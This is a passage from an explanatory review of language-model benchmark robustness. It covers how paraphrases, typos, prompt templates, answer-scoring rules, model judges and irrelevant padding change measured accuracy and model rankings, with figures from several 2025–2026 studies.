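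The amount of reordering also depends on the kind of edit. Romanou and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's correlation, which also equals 1 when two rankings match. For six models, one swap between neighbours gives 0.94. Free paraphrasing gave an average of 0.89, equivalent to about two such swaps, while edits involving quotation marks and line breaks gave 0.67 and 0.63. Lunardi and colleagues tested only paraphrases and ranked models by their median score over 1,000 mixed sets, which reduces the effect of individual wordings. Romanou and colleagues ranked models after each edit separately, from one run, so chance probably produced some of the changes.

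Papers can describe similar numbers in opposite ways. Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards brittle, yet the τ between model rankings before and after synonym replacement was 0.98 on MMLU, 0.93 on SQuAD and 0.89 on AMEGA. They counted two rankings as strictly equivalent if the whole confidence interval for τ lay above 0.9, and only MMLU passed. They attribute the weaker agreement on the other two benchmarks to task complexity. Test length may also be a reason, since MMLU had 15,858 questions, against 1,000 for SQuAD and 135 for AMEGA, and models with close scores are more likely to change places by chance on a short test.

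A customer can therefore rely on a benchmark to tell a strong model from a weak one, however the questions are worded. The ranking of two models a couple of points apart is much less reliable, and people are often choosing between models that close.

### Whether stronger models lose fewer points

On MMLU, Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more accuracy when synonyms replaced words in the questions. The correlation between the drop and the logarithm of model size was 0.84. They take this as evidence that scale can make a model more fragile, but much of the correlation comes from small models that had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the clean questions, about what guessing would give, and lost 0.9 points. Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3% and gained 0.3.

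The 18 models with clean scores above 60% all lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, and the most accurate models did not have the smallest losses. Qwen3 4B fell by 9.7 points from 66.0%, and the much larger Qwen3 235B fell by 9.4 from 85.5%. But if guessing scores 25%, the larger model lost about 16% of its accuracy above that level, while the smaller one lost about 24%. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose fewer points, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67.

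In the figures from Romanou and colleagues, the evidence that stronger models have smaller drops depends largely on one model. Across the eight models in the table above, the correlation between clean accuracy and the average drop is −0.85. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model and the one with the largest drop, it is only −0.30, and seven models are too few to say whether that remaining relationship is real. Qwen3 8B was more accurate than Qwen3 4B on clean questions but lost more on average, nearly all because of the quotation marks.

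Written reasoning, which gives a model a chance to notice and repair a garbled word, reduced the drop only slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues asked the model the same questions with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised clean accuracy from 92.0% to 93.0% and reduced the drop from 2.8 points to 2.4, a statistically significant effect. They also had GPT-5 grade the reasoning, and it gave lower grades on perturbed questions, so the edits had affected the reasoning itself. Lunardi and colleagues combined written reasoning with a majority vote over five attempts. This usually raised accuracy by less than 3% and made models somewhat less consistent.

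### Is robustness a separate trait?

Romanou and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer a model's robustness from its average performance. Their main evidence is that prompt edits accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness for most of the open-weight models, regardless of size, and for more than a quarter in Claude and GPT-5. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues nearly the opposite, that a model becomes robust on a task as it masters the task and that researchers could spend less effort measuring robustness separately.

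One study tested nine open models on six datasets, from judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). It ran 100 questions from each dataset in 24 configurations, with changes such as paraphrases, random strings, different worked examples and different temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words). A question counted as consistent only if the model gave the same answer all 24 times. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across the combinations of model and dataset. On IMDB, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%.

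Some of this relationship is arithmetic. Suppose a model has accuracy p, averaged over 24 versions of each question. The average question then has 24(1 − p) wrong answers. Even if those errors are spread as widely as possible, with at most one to a question, the share of questions answered correctly in every version is at least

1 − 24(1 − p).

A model that averages 99% accuracy across all 24 versions of the questions must answer at least 76% of the questions correctly in every version, so it can be inconsistent on at most 24% of them.

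Ashury-Tahan and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and compared the results with a random baseline. In this baseline, a model with accuracy p answers each of the 24 versions correctly with probability p, independently of the others, so it gets all of them right with probability p²⁴.

| Accuracy | Random baseline, p²⁴ | Smallest possible share right in all 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
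| 97% | 48% | 28% |
| 99% | 79% | 76% |

The models were far more consistent than this baseline predicts. On IMDB, it predicted consistency between 33% and 54%, and it predicts almost none when accuracy is below about 80%.

But the baseline assumes that all questions are equally hard, which isn't true of any real dataset. A model that always gets the same 97 out of 100 questions right and the other three wrong is perfectly consistent. If it instead always gets 90 right and has a 70% chance on each version of the other ten, its accuracy is still 97% and its consistency is about 90%. The baseline is 48% in both cases. Beating it therefore shows that some questions are reliably easier than others for the model, which we would expect anyway, but not that mastery brings any additional resistance to rewording. A more demanding baseline would use each question's own difficulty, estimated from repeated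 runs of the same prompt, so that we could measure how many extra answer changes the rewording caused.

The 92.4% figure also pools very easy datasets with very hard ones. Much of the relationship could arise because every model is steady on film reviews and unsteady on graduate science. That would help someone decide which tasks to give a model, but not which of two models to use for the same task. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues themselves report a clear counterexample. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but 78% and 56% consistent. On MMLU, a 6-point gap in accuracy came with a 40-point gap in consistency.

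With 100 questions per dataset, a difference of 22 questions is too large to be explained by the sample of questions. The cause is less clear, because some of the 24 configurations changed the temperature or the worked examples but not the question. The smaller model may handle rewording no worse than the larger one but be more sensitive to randomness in its own output.

They also reanalysed ToRR, an older benchmark of questions about tables, and found a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness at the dataset level. Models with similar scores on ToRR usually had similar robustness. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 43%, with robustness of 56% and 57%. The gpt-oss pair may therefore be unusual, but it shows that models with equal accuracy can differ in consistency.

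Lunardi and colleagues found that accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters, but −0.51 among smaller ones. Four of the weakest models had identical accuracy, to two decimal places, on all six benchmarks. This would happen if they picked the same option number every time, which would make their answers consistent whether or not they were correct.

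The disagreement with Romanou and colleagues is partly about what to measure. Their brittleness score is the share of variance in correctness that prompt edits account for. That variance shrinks as a model approaches 100% accuracy, so the share can be large even when very few answers change. A highly accurate model may therefore look brittle by this score but steady by a count of consistent answers, which is more informative for a user who sees only the answers.

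High accuracy on a task is therefore decent evidence that most of a model's answers will stay the same when the question is reworded, especially when accuracy stays close to 100% across several formats. It is weak evidence about which of two similarly accurate models is steadier. The gpt-oss models, for example, had similar accuracy on BoolQ but differed in how steady their answers were.

### How quickly the figures go out of date

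Published results about language models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) reran tests of 50 widely cited claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a claim expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. They found that 44% of the claims had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger. Most of the claims had expired or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication. In 2023, for example, 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied in short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any.

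One expired claim, closely related to formatting, was that models overlook facts in the middle of a long prompt. A fact's position could therefore determine whether they used it, but newer models mostly find these facts. Expired claims mostly concerned failures of capability, while claims that persisted or strengthened mostly concerned preferences and judgement. Sensitivity to surface changes may involve both. Reading through typos looks like a capability, while a habit of choosing option A looks more like a preference, so there is no reason to assume that typo sensitivity and this habit will fade at the same rate. The verdicts describe trends across all 20 models, so an expired effect can remain strong in some of them.

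Research on robustness has to keep up with this pace, and most comparative studies lag behind it. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models, most of them journal articles. Of those from 2026, 68.7% evaluated models at least a year old, and the median age was 531 days. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on Queen and Zou's work, cites an April 2026 article that compared students with generative AI in general but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

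Although this version of *Brittlebench* is from October 2026, the GPT-5 it tested dates from August 2025, and Llama 3.1 8B, which had the 21-point drop, came out in 2024. The figures are good evidence about those models in those settings, but finding the drop for a newer model, or for GPT-5 with full reasoning switched on, would require running the test again.

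## How much of the drop comes from the way answers are scored?

The rule for deciding which answers are correct can cause a drop in measured accuracy by itself. If a change to the prompt makes a model phrase its answers differently, the scoring program may fail to recognise correct ones, and the benchmark then records a drop even though the model answers just as many questions correctly.

### Option probabilities and text patterns

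Two older scoring methods are still common. In option-probability scoring, also called log-likelihood scoring, the model never writes a reply. The program sends the prompt, reads off the probability the model gives to each answer option as the next piece of text, and records the most probable one:

recorded answer = the option k with the highest P(option k | prompt).

Suppose a model receives the photosynthesis question and gives "B" a probability of 0.60 and "A" 0.20. The program records B, which is correct. With a new template, the model might start a full sentence instead, giving "The" a probability of 0.97 and the four letters a combined 0.03. If A gets 0.012 and B gets 0.010, the program records A, even though the model might have written "The answer is B" if it had been allowed to finish its sentence.

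Lunardi and colleagues used a similar method, counting the single most probable next token as the answer. They kept the template the same and changed only the wording of the question, so the accuracy drops they measured are less susceptible to this problem than drops caused by changing the template.

The other method lets the model write a reply, then searches it for a fixed text pattern, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. This search can fail for simple reasons. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), which examines a maths benchmark in several languages, points out that one scoring script treats the full stop as the decimal point, although French and German use a comma. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a program that took the last option mentioned anywhere in the reply. When a model gave its answer and then explained why the others were wrong, the program took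 an option from the explanation instead. On one test, this gave the model that wrote less a false advantage of 29.8 points.

### How a correct answer loses its mark

Suppose the original template asks only for a letter, and a new template asks the model to explain its reasoning. The table shows how two simple rules would score invented replies to the photosynthesis question, where the correct answer is B.

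| Reply | Rule 1: does the reply begin with B? | Rule 2: is B the last option letter mentioned? | A human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Plants absorb carbon dioxide, so the answer is B. | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| The answer is B, because plants give off oxygen (A). | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Carbon dioxide | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Both A and B | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

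Whether such errors create a robustness drop depends on whether they become more common after the edit. Let a be the model's true accuracy, r the share of correct replies that the program accepts, and f the share of wrong replies that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = r × a + f × (1 − a).

Let r be the share of correct answers that are marked correct, and f the share of wrong answers that are marked correct. If r and f are the same for both versions of the benchmark, the measured drop is the true drop multiplied by (r − f), so scoring errors that stay constant make a drop look smaller. Scoring errors that change between versions can create a drop where there is none. Suppose true accuracy stays at 80% and f is zero, but r falls from 99% to 70%. Measured accuracy then falls from 79.2% to 56%, and all 23.2 points of the drop come from scoring.

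Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that their scoring method had lowered accuracy in some of their own results. They tested small open models on five benchmarks, with five versions of each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, one version asked the model to think step by step and put the letter on the last line. Their program accepted a reply only if the reply or its last line began with the correct letter. All five of their main models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The models had often put the letter inside a sentence, where the program did not count it.

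| How they scored the step-by-step replies | Mean accuracy | Drop from the other prompts (79.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply or last line begins with the correct letter | 14.2% | 65.4 points |
| Search for phrases such as "Final answer: B" | 75.5% | 4.1 points |
| Add a cue for the final answer and let the model choose one letter | 80.8% | −1.2 points |

The first two rows use the same replies, so scoring accounts for about 61 points of the 65-point drop. Another rule, which searched backwards through the reply for a standalone letter, gave accuracies between 47% and 71%. So a researcher who noticed the problem could still report a large drop or almost none, depending on how they fixed the scoring.

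Such extreme cases are unusual. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On one benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when graded by option probabilities and 45.7% when graded by matching a text pattern, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. Neither method always gave lower scores, and the median gap among the eight affected models was 2.8 points. On the same benchmark, Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, scored 0.3% when its reply had to match the stored answer exactly and 80.0% when the reply only had to begin with that answer.

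One failure came from a limit on reply length rather than from phrasing. A benchmark limited replies to five tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3% because the scoring program found matching letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

These are differences between scoring methods, and they add to a robustness drop only if the edit changes how well a method scores answers. But an ordinary scoring error could be as large as the few points strong models typically lose under mild edits.

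### A model judge across twelve templates

The best-known paper attributing the drop to scoring is *Flaw or Artifact?*, in which Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks. They had GPT-4o write 12 prompt templates that differed in their instructions, their option labels (letters or numbers) and how they asked for the answer. They then compared the older scoring methods with a model judge, which is a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct. They gave their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and instructed it to check whether the reply's final answer matched the correct one, without answering the question itself.

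With option-probability scoring, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers. The judge also made model rankings more consistent across templates. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between rankings from different templates for the four open models that both methods could score.

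| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. A value of 0.92 therefore means that most pairs of templates gave the same ranking or differed by one swap. The ranking on GPQA Diamond was still unreliable when a judge scored the answers.

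The gain appeared in an older model as well as recent ones. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%. We would expect both changes if the older scoring method had been missing correct answers.

These multiple-choice comparisons change more than the marking, because option-probability scoring doesn't let the model write anything, whereas the judge scores a written reply. Some of the improvement may come from letting the model answer in its own words, and a careful text pattern applied to the same replies might have done nearly as well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the older method also scored written replies. It simplified each mathematical expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the correct answer. Rankings were equally steady under that method and the judge, with a correlation of 0.96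 for both. Recognising the different forms a correct answer can take seems to be the important thing, and it doesn't always require another language model.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tried another way of doing this for multiple-choice questions. They replaced the option letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer. A small model then matched each reply to the option closest in meaning. Across 13 open models and several benchmarks, this cut the variance in accuracy between option orders to about a third of its original value (a little over 40% less in standard deviation) and lowered average accuracy only slightly.

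Another test used random words, with a correct answer chosen at random. Some models scored above 95% when the options had letters, because the correct answers in the worked examples gave away the position of the right one. Without letters, several fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. A better scoring program alone could not have fixed this, since the models had chosen those letters.

### The instability that people still found

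Consistent scores can still be inaccurate, since a judge that accepted every reply would produce scores with a standard deviation of zero. Hua and colleagues therefore had three students check the judge by hand. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The judge's verdicts agreed closely with theirs on most benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions with the same correctness in all 12 templates |
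|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six combined | 73% |

Hua and colleagues seem to read these figures too generously when they conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. At least one template changed whether the answer was right for 27% of the questions, and for nearly half of those in GPQA Diamond. A rigid scoring program can't explain this, because people marked the answers. Random variation between runs probably explains little of it, since the models always chose their most probable next token. Average accuracy presumably held steady because the gains and losses largely cancelled.

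On ARC-Challenge, most of the variation in average accuracy came from scoring, but a real sensitivity to the template remained. The experiment didn't test typos. Its templates changed the instructions and the requested answer format, which directly affect how a model phrases its reply. A misspelling in a question doesn't change the requested format, so scoring probably explains less of the drop caused by typos. For edits around the whole prompt, the share explained by scoring may be somewhere in between. Romanou and colleagues asked for a letter on all their multiple-choice questions, yet some models still lost a lot of accuracy when quotation marks surrounded the prompt, perhaps partly because their replies became unreadable.

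### The judge's own sensitivity

A model judge is itself a language model with a prompt, and researchers have found that its verdicts can also depend on wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, present their work partly as a reply to *Flaw or Artifact?*: if a judge removes a benchmark's sensitivity to wording, someone needs to measure how much the judge adds. They tested 25 judges on 880 items. One instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another whether it was "accurate". They also repeated each instruction unchanged, to see how often a judge disagreed with itself anyway. Their measure is

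effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between identical repeats.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found an average effect of −5.7 percentage points for factual statements. For rating the coherence of summaries, the average was −18.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but it shrank to −7.4 when they reduced the scale to high and low. The effects were smaller for choosing the more relevant passage or the better response. After allowing for similarities between judges from the same company, they could not establish that these two smaller effects were large enough to matter in practice. They had no independent check that the paired instructions asked for exactly the same judgement.

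In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two responses. Rewording the judging prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the responses were deliberately close in quality and an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority even when the prompt stayed the same.

These results are a limited objection to *Flaw or Artifact?*, because its judge only had to check each reply against a supplied answer. That is easier than deciding what is true, coherent or better, as the judges in the other two studies had to do. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, every model's average accuracy changed by less than one point. They did not reword the judge's instructions, though.

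A robustness drop is the difference between scores on two versions of a benchmark, both graded with the same judging prompt. An unusually strict or lenient prompt affects both scores, so much of its effect should cancel, though it could still make scores from different research groups hard to compare. The greater danger for a robustness test is a judge that is influenced by the form of the reply, for example by accepting more wrong answers when they come with a long explanation. None of these experiments isolates that effect.

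Judges can be too lenient. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that a human check showed a judge gave too much credit on multiple-choice questions, so the researchers went back to extracting the letter with text patterns. Their program could not extract a letter from only 1.5% of 345,600 replies. By the formula above, a judge that accepts every correct reply and 10% of wrong ones would turn a true drop of 10 points into a measured drop of 9.

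A compromise is to use a model to find the chosen answer in the reply but not to grade it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used text patterns first, then gave GPT-4o-mini the question and the reply and told it to extract the chosen letter. An ordinary program can then compare that letter with the correct one.

### Moving the instruction

Better scoring doesn't remove every large effect of a template. Karmakar and Chatterjee also tested a template that puts the instruction and the list of labels before the text and the request for an answer after it. They compared it with the average of three prompts that kept the instruction next to the text. On two tasks with very short inputs, sorting news items by topic and judging whether film reviews are positive, all five main models did worse with this template, by 6.1 to 47.1 points.

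| Model | News topics: instruction adjacent → moved | Film reviews: instruction adjacent → moved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% → 27.6% | 84.2% → 62.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 81.8% → 47.4% | 92.1% → 86.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.7% → 33.8% | 92.3% → 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.9% → 41.6% | 88.4% → 43.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.2% → 66.0% | 89.7% → 83.2% |

On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change had little effect, ranging from a loss of 6.3 points to a gain of 4.3. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a lone sentence far from its instruction may look like text to continue, whereas a longer question makes the task clear. They did not test this explanation.

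Position may not be the only cause, because the prompts also differed in wording and one of the three comparison prompts included worked examples. Mistral's 43.4% on film reviews is below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so some of its replies may have contained no readable label. If the model continued the review instead of classifying it, it failed the task, even if it could have judged the review correctly under another prompt. A more flexible scoring program would find no label in such a reply, and a person would find the reply useless.

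### Readers and software

Someone using a chatbot has no trouble when it answers "Carbon dioxide" instead of "B", and may prefer it. If accuracy drops because the scoring doesn't recognise such answers, the drop exaggerates the loss of reliability for that person. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight cybersecurity benchmarks aimed to test whether models follow an answer format, so they scored replies by their meaning.

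Software that acts on a model's reply can fail when the answer is right but the format is unexpected. For example, a company might use a model to label customer messages and a program to send each one to the right department. If the program expects "Refund" and receives "This customer would like a refund", it may not send the message to any department. Karmakar and Chatterjee saw a comparable failure when they asked models to state their confidence as a number. With one wording of the film-review task, Mistral-7B gave a number that their program could read in only 0.2% of cases, although it did much better with some other wordings.

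*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts a reply with no extractable answer as wrong because such failures partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. That is reasonable for a model whose output goes straight into software. But companies rarely use the benchmark's scoring program, and they can often improve their own or restrict the model to a list of permitted labels. The benchmark's failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a company's own system will fail, though it is a reason to test that system.

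A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model gave wrong answers or replies the scoring program couldn't read. In one cybersecurity task, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's program ignored the unreadable replies and scored the model at 100%, while counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. Publishing the share of unreadable replies for both the clean and the perturbed version would let a chatbot developer and a software engineer each find the figure they need. Keeping the replies would let either of them apply a different scoring rule later.

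## What does an average drop hide about individual questions?

Even with perfect scoring, a robustness drop shows only the net effect of a perturbation. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After someone rewords the questions, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 9 of the other 20 right.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 70 | 10 | 80 |
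| Wrong originally | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

Accuracy dropped by 1 point, but 12.5% of the model's correct answers became wrong. In total, 19 answers flipped, meaning they changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model got 70% of questions right in every version (all-variants accuracy) and 89% right in at least one version (any-variant accuracy).

Flips that cancel out also make the drop itself less certain. With b losses and c gains among n questions, the standard error of the drop is

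√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

The standard error of the drop here is 4.4 points, so the observed 1-point drop is compatible with no drop or a 9-point drop. If the model had lost one correct answer and gained none, the drop would still be 1 point, but its standard error would be only 1 point.

Flips that cancel out do not raise the number of errors, so someone who asks each question once, in their own words, still gets about 80% correct answers. But the flips matter to people who rely on particular answers. A company might check 80 answers in one wording, then rewrite its prompt template and find that 10 of them are now wrong. Two customers who ask the same thing in different words might also get contradictory advice.

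### How often a paraphrase changes the answer

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counted such changes for 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1. It used two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. None of the questions were multiple choice.

The researchers made their paraphrases in three stages. GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question, following a tip such as "reorder the clauses" or a tone such as "formal". A program then discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. Finally, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two versions meant the same thing, and a smaller model checked that each version implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending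 on the benchmark.

Average accuracy mostly changed by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Faghih and colleagues also compared the label for each question's original wording with the most common label across its paraphrases. The two differed for up to 23% of questions, a share they call the mismatch rate. In up to 47% of the paraphrase sets, the model's answers received at least two different labels.

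The small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both in the original wording and by majority vote. The published percentages imply that it answered 65 of 385 questions correctly in the original wording, then lost 22 of those correct answers, about a third, and gained 22 others.

The model's mismatch rate on TruthfulQA was 23.1%, or 89 questions, but only 44 of those were flips between right and wrong. The factual benchmarks have a third label, "not attempted", for replies like "I don't know", and the other 45 questions moved between that label and "incorrect". On SimpleQA, the same model had a mismatch rate of 21.8% but answered only about 1% of questions correctly, so at most 1.7 of those 21.8 points can involve a correct answer. The mismatch rates therefore combine flips between right and wrong with changes between a wrong answer and no answer. A user would certainly notice if a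 model gave a confident wrong answer to one wording and declined to answer another, but that isn't a loss of knowledge.

Flip rates, which count only changes in correctness, are easier to interpret. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong and the share of originally wrong answers that became right, with correctness decided by majority vote.

| Model and benchmark | Original accuracy | Correct answers lost | Other answers corrected |
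|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 1.9% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 31.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | 77.8% | 10.9% | 23.3% |

Some of the remaining flips probably come from imperfect paraphrases. Also requiring GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase lowered GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate from 2.7% to 1.4%, and GPT-4.1's from 3.1% to 2.0%. The rates for weaker models hardly changed.

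A majority vote also hides some disagreement. Suppose a model answers the original question correctly and then gets five of eight paraphrases right. The question has not flipped by majority vote, but it has if one changed result is enough to count as a flip. Counting each paraphrase separately gives a flip rate of 37.5%. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about medical images, reports flips per paraphrase, so its flip rates are not comparable with those from Faghih and colleagues. It found that flips were 11 times as common in some models as in others on the same benchmark.

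### Right every time or right at least once

The next table shows how far apart all-variants and any-variant accuracy can be on TruthfulQA, where Faghih and colleagues computed both over the paraphrases.

| Model | Original wording | Average over paraphrases | All variants | Any variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
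| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning | 81.8% | 80.3% | 69.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 35.7% | 38.6% | 16.9% | 63.0% |

The paper gives conflicting all-variants figures for the maths benchmarks (70.0% and 87.2% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K), so its figures for the factual benchmarks are safer to rely on.

Faghih and colleagues interpret any-variant accuracy as knowledge that the model has but doesn't always retrieve. They argue that a model writing a free answer is very unlikely to name the right city by luck. This is persuasive for obscure facts but less so for TruthfulQA, where some questions amount to yes or no and a model with several attempts will sometimes guess correctly. Even if the wording stayed the same, a model that answered each question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, would get more questions right at least once than it got right on the first attempt.

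Both figures depend on the number of versions. Adding a version can never raise all-variants accuracy or lower any-variant accuracy. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly, its all-variants accuracy would be 90% with two versions and 63% with nine. Studies that use different numbers of paraphrases can therefore report different gaps for the same model.

If a model contains the knowledge needed to answer a question, it might retrieve it by rewording the question. Faghih and colleagues tested this on part of SimpleQA by prompting models to write several paraphrases and then give one answer. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models.

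| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |

The change is presented as a partial remedy, but GPT-3.5-turbo's share of correct answers rose by only 3 percentage points while its share of wrong answers rose by 29, as it mostly stopped saying "I don't know". When it did answer, its accuracy fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4o was the only model whose share of correct answers fell, but its accuracy when it answered rose from 45% to 49%. Only GPT-4.1's result looks like a modest improvement without a serious drawback.

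Written reasoning had mixed effects as well. It cut Qwen-3 8B's mismatch rate from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA but raised it from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA. Reasoning can help a model work through a maths problem or spot a misconception, but it presumably helps less with recalling a fact the model has only partly learned.

### Meaningless text in front of the question

Flips also occur when the question stays the same. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words made from random letters before benchmark questions. The added text contains no information about the answer, so any effect on accuracy is unwanted.

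They ran each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts. This gives a probability of a correct answer in both conditions, so a question can change partly, for example from 90% to 60%. For question i, let sᵢ₀ be the probability without the text and sᵢⱼ the probability with text j. With M texts, the average change is

Δᵢ = (1/M) × Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀.

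Their instability score ignores the direction of the change. For N questions,

instability = (1/N) × Σᵢ |Δᵢ|.

Worst-tail degradation looks only at the harm. It ranks the questions by Δᵢ, takes the 10% with the largest losses (m questions in all) and averages those losses:

worst-tail degradation = −(1/m) × (sum of the m lowest values of Δᵢ).

In the example of 100 questions, ten values of Δᵢ are −1, nine are +1 and the rest are 0. The average change is −1 percentage point and the instability is 19%. The worst-tail degradation is 100%, because the model went from right to wrong on every question in the worst tenth.

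The next table gives the results for OpenAI's gpt-5.5, which was the steadiest of the models run without reasoning, and for Mistral-Large-3, which was one of the least steady. All figures are in percentage points, corrected for chance.

| Benchmark | gpt-5.5: average change | Instability | Worst tail | Mistral: average change | Instability | Worst tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
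| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| SimpleQA | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

On GPQA, Mistral's average accuracy fell by 3 points, but in the worst tenth of questions the chance of a correct answer fell by more than half. The low figures on Humanity's Last Exam are less reassuring because Mistral answered only 5.1% of those questions correctly without the extra text, so its accuracy could not fall far. The extra text can also raise average accuracy. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA but also had the highest instability of any model there, at 13.6.

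Prompts rarely contain ten thousand tokens of gibberish, but Zhang and colleagues used them to isolate the effect. gpt-5.4 was also unstable when they used random web pages or earlier, unrelated questions with answers. Long, mostly irrelevant inputs are common when a model works through search results or program logs, so the result probably applies to such work, though the exact figures may not.

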